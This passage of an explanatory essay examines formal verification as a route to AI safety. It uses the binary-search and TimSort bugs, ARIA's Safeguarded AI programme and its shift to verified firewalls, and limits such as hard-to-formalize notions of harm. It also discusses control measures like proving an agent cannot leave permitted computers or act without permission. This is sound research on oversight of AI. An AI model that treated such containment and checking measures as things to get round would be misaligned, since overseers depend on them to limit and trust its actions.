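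Binary search is a small example of this. Bentley's proof used ordinary arithmetic as its world model, but people could replace that with an exact model of Java's 32-bit numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect to have an exact model of the world. They would use several models and allow for more effects than can actually happen, so that any errors are on the side of safety. That is sensible, but it covers only the possibilities that somebody has thought to include, and for decades nobody considered that the sum of two list positions could be too large for a 32-bit number.

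### Where the proof programmes stand in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed these ideas with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

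The plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the work on developing specialized AI. Ordinary models were improving so fast that he expected them to have many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. As a first demonstration, he suggested a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections in power grids and water systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency also dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as energy grids and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann now runs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it.

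In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million meant for training AI now goes towards tools that help large numbers of AI agents produce verified software. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine with particular care. Part of the programme therefore aims to help them do this, for instance by showing them unusual cases that a specification allows.

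The narrower goal is much more realistic. An earlier American programme showed that verified software on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends using formal verification for the systems around an AI, for example to prove that an agent can't leave the computers it has permission to use. But a secure firewall falls far short of guaranteeing what an advanced AI will do.

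### Sorting has a specification

Everyone agrees that a sorting program must return the same items in order, and that TimSort must also keep equal items in their original order. When TimSort crashed, nobody had to debate whether that was acceptable. Programmers did argue about whether binary search must handle a billion items, but adding one line to the precondition would settle that.

There is no such agreement about how an AI should behave. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI must never do anything likely to harm a person. Making the rule precise requires defining both harm and causing, and they admit that neither is easy to formalize in general. The definitions would have to settle whether a surgeon's incision counts, or an honest reference that keeps someone from getting a job. They suggest using several specifications at once and having society decide together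 which risks to accept. Filan's approach has a similar problem. Before developers can search a network's pseudocode for dangerous goals, they need a definition of a goal that applies to code, and he concedes that nobody has a satisfactory one.

AI may not be able to supply the missing definitions either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when researchers translate ordinary language into formal specifications, the results usually follow the rules of the notation but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on an incorrect specification can give false confidence.

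A sorting program's surroundings are also unusually simple, because a list doesn't react to the program that sorts it. People change their behaviour in response to an AI. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to sharing the road, which would make the cars' earlier safety record unreliable as a guide.

A complete specification isn't always necessary, however. De Gouw's team proved that the repaired TimSort never crashes, but didn't prove that it sorts. Developers could likewise prove that an AI agent can't delete files or send money without permission, and they wouldn't have to define good behaviour to do so. But blocking bad actions doesn't ensure that an agent does its job well. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes an experiment with agents that carried out transactions for customers. Even when a checker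 stopped most individually unsafe actions, the agents did not reliably complete their tasks safely.
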